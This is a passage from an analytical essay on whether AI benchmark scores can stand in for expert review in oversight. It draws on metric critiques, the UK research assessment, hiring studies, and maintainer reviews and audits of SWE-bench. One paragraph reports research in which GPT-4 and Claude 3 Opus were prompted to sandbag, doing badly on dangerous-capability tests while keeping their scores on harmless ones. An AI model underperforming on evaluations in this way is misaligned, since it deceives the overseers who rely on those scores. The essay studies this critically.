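Warnings attached to a ranking may not change how people use it. The committee behind the UN's Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life, published a long report on how much the ranking oversimplified. Most readers ignored the report, and governments worked hard to move up the ranking even though no reward or penalty depended on it. Readers could also ignore an AI developer's careful notes under a table of scores.

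Capture can also happen without anyone noticing. In what Nguyen calls application capture, people still describe their values as before but use the metric to make decisions. A safety board might sincerely say that it cares about harm to customers, yet ask at every meeting only whether the safety score passed the threshold. A board that uses the score as a convenient stand-in is not captured if it regularly checks whether the score still serves its purpose and replaces it if not. An outsider could check the minutes for the last time the board changed or dropped a measure because of something it had learned from a source other than the score.

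### The same complaint about AI benchmarks

Raji, Bender and colleagues made a related argument about AI in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), which criticised benchmarks presented as measures of general ability. As Eriksson and colleagues summarise it, presenting a benchmark this way misrepresents what a dataset can measure, hides the subjective choices in the data and encourages people to misuse the models that do well. Every dataset contains specific tasks that people chose, so a high score shows success at those tasks.

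Developers kept making broad claims. In December 2023 Google announced that a Gemini model had scored 90.0% on MMLU, a set of about 15,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and called it the first model to outperform human experts on the test. In The Markup's 2024 article *Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests*, Emily Bender said she wouldn't take a medical question to a language model, but might if someone presented its exam score as a credential. Models have improved enormously since then, but her point still stands because it is about what passing an exam qualifies a system to do. Rowan Zellers, who led the work on HellaSwag, a widely used benchmark, told The Markup that "we kind of just made these benchmarks up".

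In *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, Burnell and colleagues (2023) criticised reducing results to one aggregate figure. They asked evaluators to break results down by type of problem and to publish the result for each test item, so that others could look for patterns.

Eriksson and colleagues reviewed about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024 and concluded that benchmarks can't yet be the only or main source of the assurances that policymakers want. One study in their review compared medical benchmarks with what clinicians said they needed from AI. Most of the benchmarks didn't match those needs, and none covered the tasks clinicians requested most urgently. Another study examined four fairness benchmarks for language models and found that their designers hadn't defined contested ideas such as "stereotype".

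For their review, Eriksson and colleagues started from the paper by Raji and her co-authors, followed citations outwards, and kept works whose main purpose was to criticise benchmarks. A regulator can use the review as a checklist of faults to look for, but not to estimate how common those faults are or how likely a given benchmark is to mislead. Much of the evidence also comes from models that developers have since replaced.

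### Four mechanisms and the evidence for each

These writers describe at least four ways that relying on scores could damage oversight. Each needs different evidence, so a critic can be right about one and wrong about another.

**Loss of context** occurs when a score omits a fact that would have changed the decision. Eriksson and colleagues describe an image classifier that detected collapsed lungs in X-rays with high accuracy, but did so by recognising the chest drains that doctors insert to treat the condition. When researchers removed the images with drains, performance fell by more than 20%. A hospital that wanted to find untreated patients would have bought the wrong tool if it had relied on the score. To show that this happens regularly, researchers would need pairs of systems with equal scores but different results in use. They would also need reviewers who could use the fuller record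 to tell the systems apart before those results were known, since almost any failure looks predictable afterwards.

A score has **false precision** when it looks more exact than the evidence justifies. If a system passes 90 of 100 randomly chosen tasks, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or 3 percentage points, so a rival that scores 87% may be just as good. Evaluators can repeat the runs to check whether the ranking stays the same, but few seem to do so. Eriksson and colleagues cite a study of 24 leading language-model benchmarks, in which no more than ten had repeated their evaluations or reported statistical significance.

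Running a benchmark more times won't help if the concept it measures is vague. A fairness score of 81.3 can be repeatable and still depend on one disputed definition of fairness. To check for this, researchers would have to score the same outputs under several reasonable definitions and see whether the systems' ranking changes.

**Optimising for a score** raises it without equally improving what it is meant to track. The evidence would be a gap between the published score and fresh tests, or real outcomes, that opens once people have a reason to care about the score. In 2023 Narayanan and Kapoor found that GPT-4 could regularly solve easy problems on the coding website Codeforces from before 5 September 2021, but none of the newer ones. This strongly suggests that the model had memorised the older answers. It doesn't show that anyone was aiming at the score, because training data can include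 test answers by accident.

Developers may also want a low score. Other researchers cited in the review prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities while keeping their scores on harmless ones. A company that wanted to avoid regulation could do the same, so an overseer has to ask whether the developer would benefit from a score that is too high or one that is too low.

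**Loss of skill** would occur if experts became worse at reading cases because they stopped doing it. Of the four mechanisms, this one has the least support in these writings. Nguyen argues that strict public measures make experts reason like beginners, but experts who stop using a skill on the job may still have it. An AI company could test for the loss by randomly assigning half its reviewers to see only scorecards for a year while the other half kept reading transcripts. Both groups would then search the same new transcripts for planted faults. New recruits would need a separate comparison, since they might never acquire the skill. If reviewers seldom learn whether their past verdicts were right, the conditions that Kahneman and Klein set for expert intuition aren't met, and there may be little skill to lose.

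### What critics reply

An expert who can't state a reason may not have a good one. A reviewer who says that an agent "feels wrong" may be responding to a real pattern or to a dislike of the company that built it. Nguyen accepts this, and says that unstated judgement can contain bias and corruption as well as expertise and sensitivity. He also favours openness where experts have only part of the knowledge a decision needs. His example is COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Its developers had to choose between different ideas of fairness, a subject on which machine-learning experts have no special authority. Similarly, AI evaluators who have never worked on a refunds desk have only part of the knowledge they need to judge an airline's agent.

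Outsiders can test an expert for some biases without understanding the expert's reasons. An organisation could remove the developers' names from transcripts and see whether the expert's verdicts change. It could also give the same transcripts to several experts who don't confer. Wide disagreement would show that they can't all be seeing the same thing, though agreement wouldn't prove them right, since they might share a prejudice.

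Another reply is that people can often state what they know if someone helps them. Interviewers helped the nurses who recognised infections in newborns explain how they did it. In Collins's division, relational knowledge should be possible to put into words with this kind of effort, and researchers are now trying to turn AI reviewers' judgement into written rubrics. Nguyen's argument still holds, because it requires only that some important expertise stay tacit. But a reviewer who appeals to tacit knowledge should first try seriously to explain it.

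If an expert's reasons can't be put into words, as the tacit-knowledge argument holds, then a safety board can't learn them from the expert's report either. The board has to take the expert's verdict on trust, and may understand the system no better than if it had received a score. Nguyen prefers oversight by fellow experts, who are least likely to misunderstand, but the public then has to trust those experts too. So the argument supports letting experts decide much more strongly than it supports the claim that overseers will understand more.

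Context also has to improve decisions, and research on mechanical prediction shows that it often doesn't, as with Sarbin's college counsellors. A follower of Nguyen could answer that anyone can look up grades, whereas it may take expertise to recognise whether an AI system has treated customers well. That is a fair answer for outcomes that are hard to recognise, but a weak one for a wrong refund of $2,000, which appears in the accounts.

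The remaining objection is that a score doesn't need to contain everything. Stephen Downes, who writes about learning and technology, points out that Nguyen's trade-off applies to data gathered from many people in many settings, and that data about one person in one setting can keep its context. *The Bondage of Data Tyranny*, a reply to Nguyen in *Issues in Science and Technology*, agrees with much of his essay but says that some sorting of people into categories is necessary. Nguyen himself wants policymakers to keep using data and to balance it against other methods.

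How much a score may leave out depends on the decision. Let x be the full record of a system's behaviour, s(x) its score and a(x) the best action for someone who knew the whole record. The score is sufficient for the decision if:

s(x) = s(x′) implies a(x) = a(x′)

A score can replace expert judgement only if any two systems with the same score should receive the same treatment. If an airline needs an agent that completes at least 85% of requests, it doesn't need to read transcripts to reject one that completes 40%. But if an agent completes 90%, its failures could come from confusing a currency field or from giving in to persistent customers, and those faults call for different responses.

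Reading transcripts also costs money, so a score may be good enough even if it leaves out something overseers need. Suppose a review costs $2,000 and would certainly find any serious fault, and such a fault would cost the airline $100,000. If the chance of a serious fault is 5%, the review saves $5,000 on average and is worth doing. If the chance is 1%, it saves $1,000, which is less than it costs. The airline can't tell from the pass rate alone which figure is closer to the truth. It has to estimate the chance from past reviews of similar agents or from the judgement of someone who knows how they fail.

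## The case for scores as one input to expert judgement

An airline that has both an agent's pass rate and a reviewer's report on the agent's transcripts can use both. Doing so is worth the cost only if experts decide better with the score than without it, and better than the airline would by using the score alone. There is good evidence for the first condition but much less for the second.

### The precedent of research assessment

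Universities have argued for decades about whether scores can replace expert judgement. The UK first assessed research nationally in 1986, and it still relies mainly on peer review, in which academics judge each other's work. In the 2014 Research Excellence Framework (REF), reviewers graded each publication from one star to four. By 2017–18 a four-star publication was worth about £10,000 a year to an English university. The 2014 REF cost an estimated £246 million, and counting citations would be far cheaper.

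Specialists in measuring research published the Leiden Manifesto, ten principles for using research metrics, in 2015. The first is that "quantitative evaluation should support qualitative, expert assessment" (Hicks, Wouters and colleagues, 2015). Reviewers can use numbers to challenge their own biases, but they remain responsible for the verdict. The specialists had seen universities promote people for reaching a threshold on the h-index, the largest number h for which a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each. The index can reach 200 in the life sciences but only 20 to 30 in the social sciences. When Australia funded universities largely by the number of papers they published, the universities responded by publishing more papers in less-cited journals.

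Leaving the verdict to experts doesn't always remove a metric's faults. Hicks and Wouters describe a group of European historians who received a low rating in a national peer review because they wrote books and the citation database indexed journals. The manifesto is advice from people who know how metrics fail, but it doesn't test whether reviewers decide better with metrics than without them.

*The Metric Tide* (2015), an independent review from HEFCE, then England's funding council for universities, examined whether metrics could replace the reviewers in the Research Excellence Framework (REF). HEFCE compared 15 metrics with the grades of 149,670 publications. The correlations were weak, and weaker still for recent work, according to WiredGov's *Metrics cannot replace peer review in the next REF*. The review concluded that metrics should "support, not supplant, expert judgement".

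Traag and Waltman (2018), in *Systematic analysis of agreement between metrics and peer review in the UK REF*, objected that the REF exists to assess institutions, not single papers. The review's correlations for single papers were about 0.2 to 0.4. For each university's publications in a subject, Traag and Waltman instead compared the share rated four stars with the share among the 10% most cited in their field and year. The correlation was 0.86 in physics and above 0.8 in four other subjects, including chemistry and clinical medicine.

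### Why averaging raises agreement

Suppose a reviewer's grade and a citation score each reflect a paper's quality plus an unrelated error, and each has a total variance of 1. Of this, 0.1 comes from differences in average quality between universities, 0.2 from differences between papers at the same university, and 0.7 from error. The two measures have only quality in common, so for single papers their correlation is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. Averaging n papers from each university divides the variation within universities, and the errors, by n. The differences between universities remain, and the correlation becomes:

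r(n) = (0.1 + 0.2/n) / (0.1 + 0.9/n)

It is 0.63 with 10 papers per university and 0.88 with 50, although neither measure has become any more accurate for a single paper.

Averaging raises agreement in this way only if universities differ in quality. It also can't remove an error that affects all of a university's papers, such as one caused by a database that omits books. If a shared error added a variance of 0.1 to the citation score, the correlation would level off at about 0.71 as more papers were averaged.

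A benchmark's average score may rank 50 agents well even if its scores for single runs are often wrong. A buyer choosing from a long list can therefore rely on the average more than a safety board worried about two wrong refunds can.

High correlations can also hide large disagreements. In mathematics, Traag and Waltman found a correlation of 0.96 between the total numbers of four-star and highly cited papers, but only 0.39 between the shares of papers in those two categories. Large departments have more of both, so the totals rise together regardless of quality. Even in physics, switching to citations would have given Oxford 22% fewer four-star publications and Aberystwyth more than three times as many.

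Some of this disagreement may come from the reviewers. Nobody has repeated the REF with different reviewers, so Traag and Waltman simulated a second round. They found that in physics, metrics differed from the reviewers about as much as they would expect two sets of reviewers to differ from each other. They still don't recommend replacing peer review with metrics, partly because researchers would start to aim for citations. There is also no independent measure of quality that could show whether the reviewers or the citations are right when they differ.

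### When managers overrule a test

Hiring offers a clearer test, because employers find out how long each new worker stays. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms hiring for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Half of the workers who left did so within 99 days, and the first weeks were paid training. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red. Recruiters saw the rating but could hire whomever they preferred.

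The firms adopted the test at different times in different places, so the researchers could compare hires made with and without it. Workers hired with the test stayed just over 25% longer, so recruiters who had a score did better than those who had only interviews and CVs.

The researchers then asked whether recruiters did better than the test when they went against it. For each person hired, they counted one exception for every better-rated applicant left unhired, then divided the total by the largest number possible. For example, a recruiter who has three green applicants and two lower-rated yellow ones, and hires one of each, makes two exceptions. Hiring both yellows would have made six, so the rate is 2/6, or 33%. The average rate in the study was 22%.

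A recruiter's exception rate is how often they overruled the hiring test. Among 445 recruiters and about 91,000 hires, recruiters whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher than a colleague's made hires who stayed about 6% less time. The test lengthened stays by about 25% at locations with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% where the rate was one standard deviation higher.

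Recruiters might have had good reasons for their exceptions that don't show up in these averages, such as a weak group of green applicants. To check, Hoffman and colleagues looked at applicants whom recruiters passed over and then hired in a later month. Green applicants passed over for a red one stayed about 14% longer than the red applicant. Those passed over for a yellow one stayed about 4% longer than the yellow applicant, a difference small enough to be chance. At the six firms that measured output per hour, the researchers did not find that exceptions brought in more productive workers.

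The study wasn't an experiment, and its records show hires but not job offers, so a recruiter whose green applicants all turned the job down would seem to have ignored the test. The recruiters also rarely supervised the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Hoffman and colleagues think private judgement may be worth more in complex jobs, and judging an AI system is more complex than hiring for data entry. Even so, recruiters were free to use what they knew, and their exceptions made the results worse on average. Anyone who wants AI reviewers to have the same freedom should have evidence that they will use it better.

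### When people abandon a formula

People may also stop using a good score because they have seen it make mistakes. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments in which people forecast either how well business students would do or how many air passengers each US state would have. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same data. In four of the experiments, the researchers randomly assigned participants to see the results of the model's forecasts, a person's, both or neither. Participants then chose whether the model's or the person's forecasts would determine their bonus.

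The model was more accurate than people in every experiment. People's errors were 15% to 29% larger on the student task and almost twice as large on the passenger task. Of the 741 participants who saw results from both, 610 saw the model do better. Yet participants who had seen both were less likely to choose the model than those who had never seen it perform. This held even among those who had seen the model do better, although in one of the four experiments that difference could have been due to chance. Seeing the model's errors lowered participants' confidence in it in every experiment, while seeing a person's larger errors lowered confidence in the person in only one.

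The participants were students and online workers, not specialists. The result also concerns what people do after seeing a formula err. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) points out that other writers often cite the result as if it showed how often people use algorithms in general.

Reviewers who read transcripts are likely to see a benchmark's mistakes. Someone who finds that a grader failed three correct answers may stop trusting it, even if their own verdicts would be wrong more often. They need to compare the grader's error rate with their own on the same runs. Dietvorst and colleagues could make a comparison of this kind because their participants made their own forecasts.

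In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, the same researchers found that people were much more willing to use a model if they could adjust its forecasts slightly. Only 32% chose it when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, but 76% did when they could move each forecast by up to 10 points on a 100-point scale. In a later experiment, 71% chose it with a 10-point limit and 68% with a 2-point limit, compared with 47% when they couldn't make any changes. Limiting the size of changes also worked better than limiting their number. In one experiment, participants who could change half the forecasts by any amount did no better than those who couldn't change any.

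Reviewers can handle ordinary doubts about a score with small adjustments. But adjustments don't help when the score measured the wrong thing, as when an agent copied its answers from a public dataset. A reviewer who can show this needs to be able to discard the score entirely.

### Three ways to combine a score with a review

An organisation can use the score as a filter, so that experts review only the systems on one side of a threshold. This saves time, but it hides the filter's mistakes. If experts read transcripts only from agents that score above 85%, they won't discover that an agent at 80% was the safest. If they read only those below 85%, they will miss an agent that scored 95% by copying answers. The threshold also encourages developers to aim just above it, as researchers do when a university promotes by h-index. Reviewing a random sample from the other side of the threshold would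 reveal some of these errors.

A second arrangement is to show experts the score while they work. The score can direct them to surprising results, such as tasks that strong agents fail and weak ones pass. But people tend to keep their own estimates close to a number they have seen, which psychologists call anchoring. In the follow-up by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who saw the model's forecasts and could use them freely gave forecasts that differed from the model's by 8 points on average, compared with 19 points for people who forecast without seeing them.

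Anchoring helped these participants because the model was better than they were. It does harm when an organisation wants the expert as a second, independent source of evidence. Suppose a score and an expert's own estimate each have an error variance of 1, and the errors are unrelated. Their average has an error variance of 0.5. If the expert sees the score and moves 80% of the way towards it, the average of the score and the expert's report has an error variance of 0.82, because the report mostly repeats the score. REF reviewers had official access to citation data in some subjects and may have looked it up in others. Traag and Waltman note that this might explain part of the agreement they found, in which case the reviewers added less than their cost suggests.

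In the remaining arrangement, experts record a judgement before they see the score. This keeps their opinion independent and makes any disagreement visible. But they have to search the transcripts without using the score as a guide, and two vivid failures may make a problem seem more common than it is. They may also defend a written verdict instead of reconsidering it. Letting them revise it after they see the score, while keeping both versions, would reduce that risk.

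Filtering by score makes sense for a buyer with 200 products to consider and little at stake in each. For a release decision about one system, an independent opinion is well worth the small effort of recording a judgement before seeing the scores.

### A rule for departures and a record of them

An instruction to "use the score, but also use judgement" allows any decision. A safety board that wants to release a product can cite the score when it is high and judgement when it is low. To prevent this, the board needs to say in advance when a reviewer may depart from the score. A reasonable rule would require the equivalent of Meehl's broken leg: a fact that the score doesn't reflect, that someone else can check in the transcripts, and that would clearly change how the system performs.

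How sure the reviewer must be depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose a system has passed its benchmark and a reviewer wants to hold it back. Let p be the chance that the reviewer is right. Holding it back is the better choice if:

p > C_hold / (C_hold + C_release)

If delaying a good system costs $10,000 and releasing a bad one costs $100,000, a reviewer who wants to hold a system that passed needs only a 9% chance of being right. A reviewer who wants to release a system that failed would need to be at least 91% sure. A board could therefore accept weaker reasons for extra caution than for waiving a failed test.

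The board can estimate p only if it records when reviewers depart from the scorecard and what happens afterward. In a hypothetical example, reviewers hold back 40 systems that had passed, and the board then tries each one in a small, closely watched pilot.

| Reviewer's reason | Systems held back | Pilot found a serious fault | Pilot found none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent copied its answers | 8 | 8 | 0 |
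| Customers differ from those in the test | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| Agent "seems evasive" | 20 | 6 | 14 |
| Total | 40 | 21 | 19 |

The reviewers were right about half the time overall, but their accuracy varied widely depending on their reasons. Sorting the record of overrides by reason could reveal the useful ones that Grove and Meehl thought might be hidden among the bad ones, although 12 cases are too few to settle much.

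Vague objections were right in only 30% of cases, but that is well above the 9% the board needs. Before relying on these objections, the board should also run pilots of systems that passed without any objection. If 30% of those also have serious faults, the reviewers' unease adds no information, and the benchmark's threshold is too low.

Without pilots, the board would never learn how a system it held back would have performed. Hoffman and colleagues faced the same problem with applicants who weren't hired, and partly solved it by following those who got a job later. An AI buyer could similarly follow products that it rejected and another company deployed, as long as that company shared its incident records. Otherwise the buyer couldn't find out whether its reviewers were wrong to reject a system.

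## Do scores agree with experts who examine the same work?

The most direct way to compare a benchmark with expert judgement is to have experts judge outputs that the benchmark has already graded. The best evidence so far comes from programming, because software projects have maintainers who routinely decide whether a code change is good enough to merge into the main version.

SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task began as a report of a bug or missing feature that someone later resolved. The agent sees the report and the old code, and writes a patch, meaning a proposed change. Hidden tests check whether the patch solves the problem and the rest of the software still works.

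### Four maintainers and 296 patches

In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, published a study in which four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches. Two worked on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest, and their projects supplied 95 of the 500 tasks. The patches came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers accepted each patch or requested changes, gave their main reason, and estimated how close it was to being ready to merge.

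METR didn't tell the reviewers whether a person or an AI had written a patch. This matters because many reviewers hold AI-written code to a different standard. In a survey reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), developers rated how willing they would be to accept a change without asking for an explanation if it had passed automated checks. For refactors, which reorganise code without changing what it does, 146 respondents were less willing to accept the AI-written change than the human-written one, and 21 were more willing.

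Maintainers also reject some good work, so METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had merged in the past. The maintainers accepted only about 68% of them. METR treated that figure as the best result anyone could expect and divided each model's acceptance rate by it:

adjusted rate = raw rate / 0.68

If the maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted rate is therefore 50%. The test scores don't need this correction because all the human patches pass the tests.

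After the adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below the test score on average, with a standard error of 2.7. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. Together, the two gaps imply roughly these averages:

| Patches | Pass the tests | Maintainers accept | Adjusted acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five AI models | 58% | 23% | 33% |
| Human developers | 100% | 68% | 100% |

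METR reports that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the benchmark's tests. The adjusted gap between the pass rate and the merge rate was 18 percentage points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Only one person reviewed the pytest patches, so pytest's larger gap could reflect either the project or the reviewer.

Maintainers rejected some patches for poor code quality, such as bad style or ignoring the project's conventions. Other patches had passed the tests but broke unrelated code or failed to solve the reported problem. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more patches that didn't work. Claude Opus 4 failed the tests less often than 3.7 Sonnet, but many of the additional passing patches had poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly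 in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Anthropic models.

METR lists several reasons not to read the gap as a limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt, whereas human developers normally revise their work after feedback, and better prompting might fix many of the quality problems. The maintainers also worked without the automated checks that projects usually run on each change. But METR asked them to ignore missing tests, which made the review more lenient. The study covers one benchmark and one harness, and includes no model released after Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the size of the gap may differ for the models of late 2026.

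### Is the gap growing?

METR also compared how fast the two measures improved. The adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, but the standard error was 5.5, so the difference could be due to chance. Among models that were the best available at release, the difference was only 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the adjusted acceptance rate rose faster than the test score.

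*Are LLMs not getting better?*, a post on the blog Entropic Thoughts, drew a much stronger conclusion from the same acceptance rates: language models had not improved at programming for over a year. The post left out one model at a time, fitted three patterns to the rest, and measured how well each pattern predicted the missing model's rate. A flat line had the smallest squared error (0.0100), followed by a single step up (0.0117) and a steady rise (0.0129).

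Five models are too few to support that. With so little data, a flat line can predict better than a sloped one just because it avoids errors in estimating the slope. The maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches also changed over the period, from patches that failed to patches that worked but were badly written, and an accept-or-reject rate can't show this progress. Entropic Thoughts acknowledges that nobody had measured acceptance as carefully for later models. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, METR researcher Joel Becker expects even large gaps to close quickly because AI capabilities double every few months. His forecast assumes that the gap shrinks as capabilities grow.

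### What the 68% means

The maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had merged. The same maintainer might accept a patch one day and reject it the next, or the maintainers may have been consistently stricter than whoever merged the patches. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because only one maintainer reviewed each patch.

The progress estimates suggest that most of these disagreements were about finishing touches. On average, the human patches were about 90% of the way to something the maintainers could merge, and about 85% of them scored 80% or more. When METR repeated its analysis with 80% progress as the pass mark, the models' results were still about half their test scores.

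Reviewer noise alone can't explain the gap, since the human and AI patches went to the same reviewers under the same conditions. But the adjustment is less certain than it looks. Let q be the share of a model's patches that deserve to be merged, and f the chance that a reviewer accepts one that doesn't. Then:

raw rate = 0.68q + f(1 − q)

Dividing the raw rate by the baseline, as METR does, gives the right answer only if reviewers never accept bad patches. If they accept 10% of them, a raw rate of 34% implies that about 41% of the patches are good, not 50%. The baseline is also uncertain, because a sample of 47 patches is consistent with a true acceptance rate of anywhere from 54% to 80%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty, which alone would put the adjusted figure between 43% and 63%. If maintainers recognised some of the old human patches, the baseline is too high and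 the adjusted figures for AI are too low.

Reviewers do accept bad patches. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 changes written by AI agents that were supposed to make software faster. All 30 had been accepted into a project's code through its normal process. Nine gave no significant gain or made the software slower. Of the 28 that came with tests, 17 had tests that the old code also passed, so those tests couldn't have shown that the change worked.

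Ordinary merge records are even harder to interpret than METR's reviews. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), researchers read 717 changes proposed by AI agents and the discussions around them. About a third of the rejected changes had no visible reason for rejection, and only 36% were clear failures by the agent. A manager who only counted merges could not tell the agent's mistakes from abandoned plans and changes that nobody discussed.

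### Wrong score or different question?

Hua and colleagues distinguish evaluation gaps from scope boundaries, which helps to sort the maintainers' objections. If a patch fixes the bug but gives its variables confusing names, the objection falls outside the test's scope. The score is correct about what it covers, but the maintainer is also asking whether the project can live with this code for years. If a patch passes the tests but doesn't fix the bug or breaks something else, the score is wrong. This is an evaluation gap, because SWE-bench is meant to test for both problems.

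The disagreement between METR's maintainers and the tests therefore has both causes. A software company that only needs a working prototype could ignore many of the complaints about style, but not the functional failures. *SecProbe* (2026), a benchmark for security repairs, also found failures of this kind. Of 100 patches that passed its tests, a security expert judged 8 incomplete because they didn't enforce the underlying security requirement. The expert saw only the patches whose two automated ratings differed by more than 20 points out of 100, so the full number could be higher.

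### Audits that found scores too low

Engineers who reviewed benchmark tasks have also found that tests fail correct work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks.

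In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test imported a function called get_annotation, a name that appeared nowhere in the task, so an agent that solved the problem with a differently named function failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work that wasn't in the task description. For example, one task's tests covered all three bugs fixed by the original patch, though its description covered only one.

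The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because its model found them hard. Even if every other task is sound, about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%, are faulty. Epoch AI had earlier put the error rate at between 5% and 10%. When OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, three engineers checked each of 1,699 candidate tasks to remove faults of this kind, but they missed many. Reviewers in the later audit had the advantage of knowing which tasks a strong model kept failing.

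METR's maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a patch worth accepting for only one task. This seems to conflict with the audit, but a maintainer can reject a working patch because its code is poor, while OpenAI's engineers were checking whether the tests would fail a working patch. An agent can also write a bad patch for a task whose tests are faulty. METR didn't choose the 31 patches at random, so they give only a rough idea of how often a patch that fails the tests is worth accepting.

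Faulty tests can make a score too low, and memorisation can make it too high. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or specific wording for some tasks, which suggests that the models had seen those tasks in training. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it recalled which release introduced a parameter that the hidden tests required. A faulty task may therefore raise the score of an agent that has memorised the answer but not that of a capable agent that hasn't.

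OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, which it later audited in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter marked 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each of these tasks, with a researcher making the final decision. Five engineers also reviewed each task separately, forming their own view before they saw the automated analysis. The agent-assisted review found 200 broken tasks and the engineers found 249, so OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

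The engineers were more likely than the AI agents to notice tests that checked too little. They named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. Such tests let incomplete work pass, as METR's maintainers found. The top published score, 80.3%, also suggests this. The best model passed about 587 tasks, but by the lower count only 531 were sound, so it must have passed at least 56 broken ones.

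AI developers have an interest in blaming benchmarks for their models' failures. Outsiders can check the specific examples that OpenAI published from SWE-bench Verified, and its audit of SWE-bench Pro also found faults that made scores too high. But OpenAI's totals depend on the judgement of reviewers it recruited and trained.

### GDPval: experts as the graders

OpenAI used expert judges instead of automated tests in GDPval, a benchmark of office work such as legal memos, sales forecasts and care plans (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks, which come from 44 occupations. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals compared an AI system's work with a human expert's without being told which was which. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in 47.6% of comparisons.

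Every comparison behind that percentage is an expert's judgement, backed by written reasons, even though the percentage looks like any other benchmark score. Few benchmarks work this way because expert grading is slow and expensive. A grader's first comparison on a task took 109 minutes on average and cost an estimated $86 in wages.

The experts often disagreed. To measure this, Patwardhan and colleagues gave each verdict a value H of 1 if the grader preferred the AI's work, 0 for the human's and 0.5 for a tie, and defined the agreement between two graders as:

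agreement = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

Agreement between experts averaged 70.8%, while agreement between the experts and OpenAI's automated grader, a version of GPT-5, averaged 65.7%. Two graders who choose opposite winners score 0 for agreement, and a tie paired with a win scores 0.5. Neither average is as high as it sounds, because two graders who picked winners by coin toss would average 50%.

The automated grader agreed with experts less often when it judged strong OpenAI models, which may mean that it favoured work like its own. Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider it a full substitute for experts. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a later study, used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the judge. Gemini agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons (72%) involving the model GLM 5.2. That looks as good as the agreement between experts, but with so few comparisons the true rate could be from about 55% to 84%.

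A win rate, like the pass rates of the two invented customer-service agents, doesn't measure how bad the failures are. When other experts reviewed work on which GPT-5 had lost, they disagreed with the original verdict in about 23% of their ratings and preferred the AI's work. Most commonly, they rated the work usable but worse than the human's. They rated it bad or catastrophic in about 29% of ratings, including about 3% for catastrophic failures such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud.

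### Research that its human counterparts rejected

Experts can also review work that nobody has written a test for. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the main question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and access to computing hardware. An author of each original paper then reviewed the result as they would a conference submission.

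The authors gave one of the agents' papers 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections. The agents had searched the literature, repaired broken computing environments and run hundreds of experiments, the kind of work that engineering benchmarks measure. Their early ideas also resembled the authors' own. But they dropped those ideas after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data, and presented weak negative results as findings. A good score on engineering tasks could be accurate without showing that an agent can tell when a research question has been answered.

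Kirgis and colleagues also had AI reviewers assess the drafts. The reviewers identified many of the faults that the authors later criticised, but listed them among minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats. The agents' own reviewer mostly gave a "weak reject", a milder verdict than the authors gave, and an outside reviewing tool recommended accepting some early drafts. Since both papers were bad, the study can't show whether the AI reviewers could recognise a good one.

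The authors knew that an AI had written the papers, and might have preferred their own approach to the question. The core research team also disclosed that it was known to doubt that AI would soon improve itself without limit. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had similar problems, but no outside expert's score is reported for it. Ordinary peer review is noisy too, and when NeurIPS had two committees assess the same papers in 2014 and 2021, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Scores of 1 and 2 are well below the borderline where such disagreements matter most, but two research questions are weak evidence about AI research in general.

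### Do scores put systems in the right order?

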